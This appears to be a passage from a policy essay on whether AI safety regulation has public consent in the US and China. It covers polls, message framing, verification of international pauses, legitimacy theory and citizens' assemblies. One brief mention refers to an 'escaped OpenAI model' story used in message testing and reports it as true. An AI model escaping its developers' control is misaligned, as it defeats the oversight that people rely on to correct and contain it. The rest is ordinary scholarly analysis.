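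The lack of a clear preference among Americans could reflect disagreement rather than indifference. Across the seven countries, people who favoured solving global problems together, even if their country gave up some sovereignty, supported international rules more than others did. If America has many people on each side, their views would cancel out in the average. People may also think of different bodies when they see the word "international". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, international scientific organisations were among Americans' top choices to decide how advanced AI develops. Some people may trust foreign scientists more than foreign governments.

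The researchers also checked whether people liked safety rules more when the rules were international. If fear of falling behind makes people choose innovation, safety's advantage should grow when other countries have to follow the same rules. Instead, it was 0.4 points smaller for international proposals than for national ones, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about one point. This is some of the best available evidence that fear of falling behind isn't usually why people choose innovation over safety.

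The result doesn't show how Americans in particular would respond, because it combines all seven countries, and a South African has little reason to worry about losing a national lead. The experiment also didn't tell people which countries an international rule would bind. An American who assumed that China would ignore the agreement would have had no reason to find the safety rule more attractive.

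People's views on international rules aren't very firm. The preference for them was 2.8 points stronger in the last set of proposals people saw than in the first, whatever the set was about. The average preference was only about three points, so much of it may have developed while people were answering the survey. It was stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing, which makes sense because a country that restricts its own military AI gains little if its enemies don't.

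### What conservative men said

The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 come closer to testing people's motives. Most of the conservative men who worried that nothing would bind China still supported a binding international agreement.

For those men, fear of falling behind seems to have been a real reason and not a cover for disliking rules. Still, even after hearing about the dangers of AI, the conservatives were only "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. A man like this may oppose a safety law both because he fears falling behind and because he distrusts bureaucracy, and a treaty with China would address only the first objection. If the treaty also created a large new agency, he might well go back to opposing limits on AI.

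The word "binding" also matters here, because the men were afraid that nothing would bind China, and a binding agreement solves that problem by definition. They might have been less keen on an agreement that China had signed but could break.

Focus groups are good for finding out how people connect ideas. A poll with a yes-or-no question about safety testing would have recorded some of these men as opponents, without showing that a condition could change their minds. But "most" of an unstated number of men could mean five out of six, and people in a group influence one another. These groups had also listened to a script in favour of safety rules, which Engagious was trying to make more persuasive, so the men may have been more willing to support an agreement than they would have been at home.

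### Public opinion in China

Reciprocal limits also need support in China, or at least its government's consent. Surveys of Chinese opinion on AI rules are scarce. Jungherr and colleagues included China in their nine-country survey, but they asked about military uses of AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious, many of whose graduates will be influential.

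About 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% said the Chinese government should regulate it. They rejected the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" by 61% to 26%. (The article's executive summary misprints some of these figures, giving support for regulation as 31% instead of 85.3%.) A student could reject that statement without wanting an agreement, for example if they thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two countries did.

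The students were less keen on a pause. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. Americans who answered similar questions in 2023 supported a pause by at least about two to one. In a separate Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite, 27% supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but 91% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. Educated Chinese people apparently want the government to supervise AI while its development continues.

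A worldwide pause would have bound American companies too, so the students' opposition can't come from fear that America would pull ahead in the meantime. Optimism about AI is the obvious explanation, but a student who wanted China to catch up also had good reason to oppose even a strictly enforced pause, because it would have preserved the American lead. Asking about a worldwide pause is therefore a better test of people's motives in the leading country than in the one behind.

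Censorship makes all these answers harder to interpret. The students took part anonymously, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and some may have feared that the authorities could identify them. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with America were political, and that the popular answers matched the government's position. But the students most often named surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI. That answer is slightly awkward in a country with such extensive state surveillance, so at least some of them were probably being frank.

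Political caution may also explain some of the Chinese results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms more strongly than people in any other country did, and this was the politically safe answer. Caution is a weaker explanation for their preference for national rules. President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, so a respondent who wanted to please the authorities could have chosen either national or international rules.

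### Distrust and inspections

Distrust is probably the biggest obstacle to American support for reciprocal limits. In the 2023 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such limits. But people can still want to cooperate with China, as about half did in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment.

An agreement doesn't have to depend on trust if each side can catch the other cheating. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Barnett and Abeyta propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

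*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a leading country and a rival six months behind to examine how much monitoring an agreement would need. If the leader pauses alone, the rival keeps going and catches up in 12 months. Catching up takes longer than six months because about four-fifths of the rival's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If both countries pause, neither loses ground and both face less risk of a catastrophe, but each would still gain by restarting in secret. Monitoring prevents this if it detects cheating early enough for the other country to respond. The agreement can last as long as that much monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating.

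The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and more computing power lets a country that cheats advance faster. In Gan's example, the rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, so each side has less time to react and needs closer monitoring. Cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months. It would last about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never begin if it cost twice as much. Gan took several of the assumptions from a fictional scenario, so these numbers illustrate the reasoning and don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

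Pollsters could use the model to write better questions. Someone who doesn't trust China to comply could still sensibly accept an agreement under which America would discover cheating in time to respond, so pollsters learn little about support for such an agreement by asking only about trust. The length of the pause could also matter, since voters who would accept one year might refuse five.

No published experiment seems to have varied whether an AI agreement includes inspections, so the evidence is indirect. The February 2026 survey that found 77% support for an AI treaty also found 79% support for nuclear arms treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require "extensive inspections and information sharing", according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Republicans were as supportive as Democrats. Americans don't trust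 Russia much either, so a treaty that names an adversary can still have wide support. Perhaps naming Russia lowered support and the inspections raised it again. But nuclear treaties have also existed for decades, and people may like them for that reason alone.

Surveys about autonomous weapons suggest that enforcement makes little difference to support for a treaty. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 74% of adults supported a treaty that banned these weapons and included an international agency to enforce the ban. In 2026, the group found 79% support for a treaty, and its published description of that treaty mentions no agency. The 2025 respondents had first read arguments on both sides, so the five-point difference may have nothing to do with the agency. Respondents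 may also assume that any treaty includes some means of enforcement.

Inspections could also reduce support, since they would probably bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, and leaves out the danger that a rival learns secrets during inspections. A voter who worries about Chinese spying may think of that danger first. Pollsters who ask only about inspecting China would therefore overstate support, and they would need to mention that Chinese inspectors would visit American sites too.

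## Can AI safety policy claim public consent when opinion depends on how the question is framed?

Supporters of AI safety rules can fairly say that most Americans agree with them in principle. They can't easily claim consent to a particular law, because support for any one law can shift by many percentage points when a pollster rewords the question. Their opponents have a weaker case, because most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but that doesn't mean they agree to do without binding rules.

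Polls alone can't settle who has consent, since people also disagree about what makes a policy legitimate.

### What makes a policy legitimate?

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, argues that a government must justify decisions that go against some people's preferences or interests. A democratic government can do so by appealing to what citizens collectively want (input legitimacy) or to the interests they share (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a standard for the process in between, which she calls throughput, based on how well the process works and how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation it is.

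Large majorities of Americans support mandatory AI safety standards, but the federal government relies mainly on voluntary ones, so its policy responds poorly to what citizens want. A policy can still be legitimate if people accept it without liking it. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation asked people to rate a mandatory test for AI programs that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant "just tolerable". About 85% found the test at least tolerable (70% rated it above 5 and 15% rated it 5), including some of the 20% who opposed it when they had to choose a side. No pollster seems to have asked whether people could tolerate having no binding rules.

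The process has been only partly fair. After Congress twice declined to override state AI laws, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), the White House followed in March 2026 with a framework of "minimally burdensome" rules that it wanted Congress to enact in place of the state laws. Asking Congress for a law is appropriate. It's harder to defend a campaign in which a nonprofit with undisclosed donors pays influencers to mention China, or the government demand that took two of Anthropic's models offline. State legislatures have mostly debated their laws in the open, but people in one state can't vote for legislators in another. Secrecy can make people doubt even a policy that works, though a fair process doesn't make up for a policy that harms them.

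Nobody can yet judge the results of AI safety policy. If Congress passes a testing law and no AI system causes a disaster, the law may have worked or may have been unnecessary. If America stays ahead in AI without such a law, the lead may have come from light regulation or from export controls on chips. Each side can promise good results for years, and nobody will be able to check. A fair process therefore matters more for AI than for road safety, where officials can count deaths to judge whether a policy works.

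### Is policy in step with the public?

In 2025, RAND researchers asked whether Americans share the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes". They concluded that the public and policy were in sync, "at least for now", and that Americans seem to think winning should be a top national priority. But they had asked people to rate the importance of American leadership by itself. When AP-NORC asked about several goals in 2026, competing with China came last. In Pew Research Center's survey that year, fewer than half called American leadership extremely or very important.

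*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) also reports that 48% of respondents to RAND's survey gave a 10 to the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave it at least a 6. The figures for American leadership were 37% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the oversight question described systems that rival or exceed human abilities, and few people would want those to go unwatched. Still, many people who want America to lead must also want its most powerful AI overseen.

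RAND is right that the White House has chosen a popular aim. But the administration uses that aim to justify removing rules, and the survey contains no evidence that people accept this.

### Is the government ignoring a majority?

Many pollsters and journalists draw the opposite conclusion, that the public wants rules and politicians won't provide them. Change Research wrote that voters who weigh the trade-off with China directly "consistently choose rules and regulation". Semafor described a disconnect between how powerful people approach the race and how voters feel about it. In *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, Zapler (2026) lists AI among several issues on which Trump has sided with a minority, and reports that 57% of Americans gave him poor marks for his handling of AI, up seven points since March, while 23% approved.

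"Consistently" is too strong, because NetChoice found that a clear majority supported helping American technology companies compete. People who rate Trump poorly on AI don't necessarily want safety tests. Some may be angry about data centres, which only 11% of Americans would want in their community.

Trump can also reply that he won an election. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Trump repealed it. Elections deserve more weight than polls, since everyone can vote and the winner has to answer for what happens next. But voters choose a candidate based on dozens of issues. According to Zapler, 48% of voters said the cost of living would matter most to their vote in the 2026 midterms, so AI can't have decided many votes. Democrats should be equally careful about treating their victory that November as a mandate for AI regulation.

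Pollsters are right that the public generally favors binding rules on AI. A politician who rejects every such rule disagrees with the public, but one who rejects a particular bill may not. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people would judge different proposals.

### Does unstable opinion authorise anyone?

A sceptic could say the public hasn't authorised either side. If people choose safety in one poll and competition in another, perhaps they have no settled preference for a government to follow. A Brookings review drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that many people held mixed or inconsistent views on AI. In the 2023 poll by America's New Majority Project, some people changed their answers after a few questions about China.

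Support for specific rules has been steadier than this suggests. The Program for Public Consultation found 81% support for mandatory testing of decision-making AI in 2024 and 79% in 2025, while support for audits of programs already in use went from 77% to 78%. Between those surveys, Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, and the White House declared a race for global dominance. If the race argument were rapidly reducing support for rules, these figures would probably have fallen. Although they were stable over time, different wording might still have produced very different numbers in both years.

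Mixed views can also be sensible, since people who want both safe AI and an American lead may not know which they value more until a real bill makes them choose.

Even if public opinion were as unstable as the sceptic thinks, a government that passed no testing law would be leaving companies to decide which models are safe to release, and it couldn't claim public consent for that either. Unstable opinion is a better argument for policies that a legislature can easily reverse than for having no policy.

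### Can people challenge the race frame?

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that politicians and campaigners help create the preferences, and even the groups, that they claim to represent. She rejects the assumption, made by RAND and the pollsters, that public opinion exists before politicians speak and that politicians then follow or ignore it. Hardly anyone had a view on "the AI race" before somebody described AI as a race, and the same is true of "AI safety". Disch therefore asks whether people can object to what leaders say on their behalf, and whether the political system encourages them to, rather than condemning leaders simply for shaping opinion.

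Americans can object to the race frame, and many do. When the White House complained that a "patchwork" of state laws threatened innovation and national security, Hayden replied that those laws show what Americans want. He works for the Institute for Family Studies, so the objection doesn't come only from the left. In China it's much riskier to challenge the government. Lawfare reports that police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera at a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. The next year the city restricted the festivities to designated venues. Even if 90% of Chinese people told a pollster that their country must beat America, that would be weak evidence of consent, because they couldn't safely have campaigned for the opposite view.

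American debate has its own weaknesses. Leading the Future's donors have given far more than the donors on the other side, and viewers can hardly challenge a political argument that reaches them as a cooking video. Disch's standard also doesn't specify how much disagreement is enough, and a country could debate the AI race openly for years and still choose badly. But nobody can meet the standard by rewording a question, which is a big advantage over counting poll answers.

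### Does hearing both sides make an opinion count for more?

If leaders always shape opinion, it seems fairer to ask people what they think after they have heard from opposing leaders. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on how competing arguments affect opinion about limits to urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants read arguments for one side, and others read arguments for both. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a strong argument usually beat a weak one, even if participants read the weak one more often. In an earlier study, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who read both sides were more likely to choose the policy that matched their existing values.

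That is a good reason to trust a two-sided result more than a one-sided one. However, Chong and Druckman call an argument strong if people find it persuasive, and an argument can be persuasive because it frightens or misleads people. "China will win" might persuade more people than a careful explanation of safety testing without being a better argument.

The timing of messages also affects opinion. In experiments from 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the recent one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A voter who hears about AI accidents in September and about the AI race with China the night before the election may vote differently from someone who hears both on the same afternoon.

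The Program for Public Consultation comes closest to applying this method to AI. It shows people arguments for and against each proposal, and experts from each side check that the arguments are the strongest available, according to its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). None of the 2025 arguments against domestic rules mentioned China or any other rival. The omission is strange because the group notes in its own summary that the White House opposes regulation because it would impede American dominance. The 79% support for testing therefore came after respondents had considered arguments about cost, innovation and bureaucracy, but not the race argument.

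The survey did include a similar argument against the treaty on autonomous weapons, that countries or terrorists who ignored it would gain an advantage. Sixty percent of respondents found the argument convincing, but 74% favoured the treaty, so at least a third must have done both. Some of the 60% may have been convinced by other claims in the same paragraph, which said that such weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safe.

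Opinion formed after hearing arguments on both sides deserves more weight as evidence of what people could accept. It is weaker evidence that they have authorised a policy, because most voters never hear those arguments. A government that relied on it would be following what voters might think if they had heard both sides, and would still have to persuade those who haven't.

### What have citizens' assemblies said?

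Deliberative polls go further than balanced surveys. James Fishkin developed them at Stanford in the 1980s (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Organisers poll a random, representative sample, give participants balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, and people who discuss complicated policies can become less divided by party.

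No published citizens' assembly or deliberative poll appears to have asked people to weigh AI safety against national competition. The most relevant American one, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* from October 2025, brought together 202 people from across the country and compared them with 273 who didn't take part. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, including its effects on work, healthcare and housing. Competition with China isn't among the listed topics. The groups were also small enough that a simple comparison of their final answers would have a margin of error of about nine points, so it could miss a moderate effect.

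A month later the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum with 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents in medicine and finance but became open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action first. So deliberation doesn't always make people more afraid of AI. But Meta, Microsoft and other companies with a commercial interest in agents were partners in the forum, and asking participants whether to slow those companies down would have been a harder test.

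Europe has held similar events. In November 2025, 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A stakeholder meeting in Edinburgh led to a call for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Neither event shows much about what Americans would give up to stay ahead of China.

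Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will. Likewise, they argue, America and China would both prefer a shared slowdown but don't trust each other to keep to it. Each country needs assurance that the other will comply, which requires inspections and a witness both sides believe. Evaluators who are chosen by the AI companies and use the companies' own definitions of danger wouldn't reassure Beijing.

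The comparison works only if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. Reassurance won't stop a government that would rather win. In Gan's model of an agreement, each country gains by restarting in secret unless the other can catch it early. It's also unclear how Chinese members of an assembly could speak freely.

Landemore proposes a faster plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would use AI companies' chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, then refine the results through online deliberation and, if there is time, citizens' assemblies. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because participants might not be representative and the models might distort their views. A bigger problem is that the companies would be running a consultation about limits on themselves.

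Even a perfect assembly might not change much, because after 200 people have spent a weekend weighing safety against the race, everyone else will still see the same advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to assemblies that meet briefly and more to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

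### What happens when AI becomes a matter of survival?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security* (1998). They distinguish issues that the state ignores, issues settled through ordinary politics, and issues that a government treats as matters of survival. Once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, leaders can break the usual rules, for example by acting in secret or bypassing the legislature. The theorists generally regard this as a failure of ordinary politics. Such consent is troubling because people agree once and then lose much of their chance to disagree.

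Some people who make the race argument invoke survival. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argues that such rhetoric turns opposition to regulation into a patriotic duty. Leaders who invoke survival normally ask citizens to give up protection from the state, but people who make the race argument mostly ask them to give up protection from companies.

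So far the AI race argument hasn't taken AI out of ordinary politics. Congress debated the state laws and left them in place, most voters still want rules, and Trump himself says the country can have guardrails. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic fits the theory better, because officials invoked national security and the company's main products disappeared before outsiders could examine the reason.

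One objection is that some threats are real. Britain in 1940 was right to treat invasion as a matter of survival, and a long public debate about air defence could have been fatal. Securitisation theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat, but not whether it should be. Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, has proposed that such treatment is justified when the threat is really existential, what it threatens is worth protecting, and the response is appropriate.

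The race argument meets these conditions only in some forms. A rival would be an existential threat if it could use advanced AI to disarm the United States, but not if it merely sold more chatbots abroad. A democracy's independence is worth protecting in a way that a company's market share isn't. Opposing a halt that binds only America might be an appropriate response to a close military race, but abolishing the duty to report accidents would do almost nothing to help win one.

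The public can consent to urgent action in advance. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that citizens' assemblies set limits on emergency action before a crisis and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts would still diagnose the technical failure, since they work faster and some details may be dangerous to share.

### Safety advocates choose frames too

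Supporters of AI safety who warn of human extinction are making claims about survival, so they should expect the same scrutiny. Barnett and Abeyta want an international coalition to restrict dangerous AI research, a more extraordinary measure than anything in the Senate's moratorium. Abiri criticises the use of national security to sell deregulation, but he also appeals to security when he warns, perhaps rightly, that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands".

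Advocates of regulation also test their messages, which is how Engagious came to use the story of the escaped OpenAI model. The AI Policy Institute reports that voters chose mandatory standards whenever they had that option, "no matter the alternative presented", but the institute wrote the alternatives itself.

Testing a message isn't manipulation in itself. If listeners misunderstand a warning, its author should rewrite it. It matters more whether the claims are true, whether the audience knows who is paying, and whether the message still persuades people who have heard a good reply. The story of the escaped model is true, but Engagious kept it because it persuaded conservatives, and a persuasive incident may not be typical. Paid posts that hide their sponsor do worse on disclosure, whichever side funds them. Neither side has published much evidence on whether its messages still persuade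 people after a good reply.

Being right about the danger wouldn't give safety experts public consent. Landemore complains that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of catastrophe, treats the public as people elites should protect, and that a European forecast about falling behind treats them as people to mobilise. Neither forecast addresses what the public wants AI to do. A safety agency that experts designed without public involvement might produce excellent results, but it would struggle to explain to citizens why they should obey it.

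### From light rules to lasting power

If the race argument persuaded a clear majority to reject a testing law, those voters would have agreed to let companies release models without outside tests, at least while the race was close. Their vote wouldn't mean they had also agreed that three companies should control the most capable AI for decades, or that a president should be able to command those companies without asking Congress.

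People seem to notice the difference. In ITIF's survey, few respondents wanted to require AI companies to give the military full access, even for national security. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above." More than half of those who chose a form of control picked a multinational or public-private partnership rather than private firms or the American government alone.

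In their results, people who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were also more likely to choose the American government or private firms. People who rated their worry at 10 had nearly four times the odds of choosing the government over "none of the above", and about three times the odds of choosing private firms, compared with otherwise similar people who rated it at 0. Worry about China had no clear link with support for either kind of partnership. This is only a correlation, and someone who trusts private firms to run AI may still want inspectors to watch them. But the pattern is what we would expect if fear of a rival made people more comfortable with concentrated AI power.

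Even real consent to concentrated power would be a problem if people couldn't withdraw it. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Similarly, a majority that lets a company or a president escape all future checks takes a choice away from later majorities. Most people accept constitutions, which also bind later voters, but constitutions usually require broad agreement to adopt, can be amended, and limit the people in power. An AI company that became too important to regulate would meet none of those conditions.

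The race argument makes this problem worse because the race has no agreed finish line. A country could pursue Sacks's goal, a world that runs on American technology, forever. The House's ten-year moratorium on state AI rules would have lasted far longer than the few months' lead he later estimated. The three-year limit in the 2026 draft is easier to defend. A legislature that believed in the race argument could go further and let the lighter rules expire every two years unless it voted to renew them, while keeping antitrust law and judicial review in force. Voters who had accepted fewer safety tests because China was close could then change their minds if the gap widened, or if the companies that benefited from the lighter rules became too powerful.
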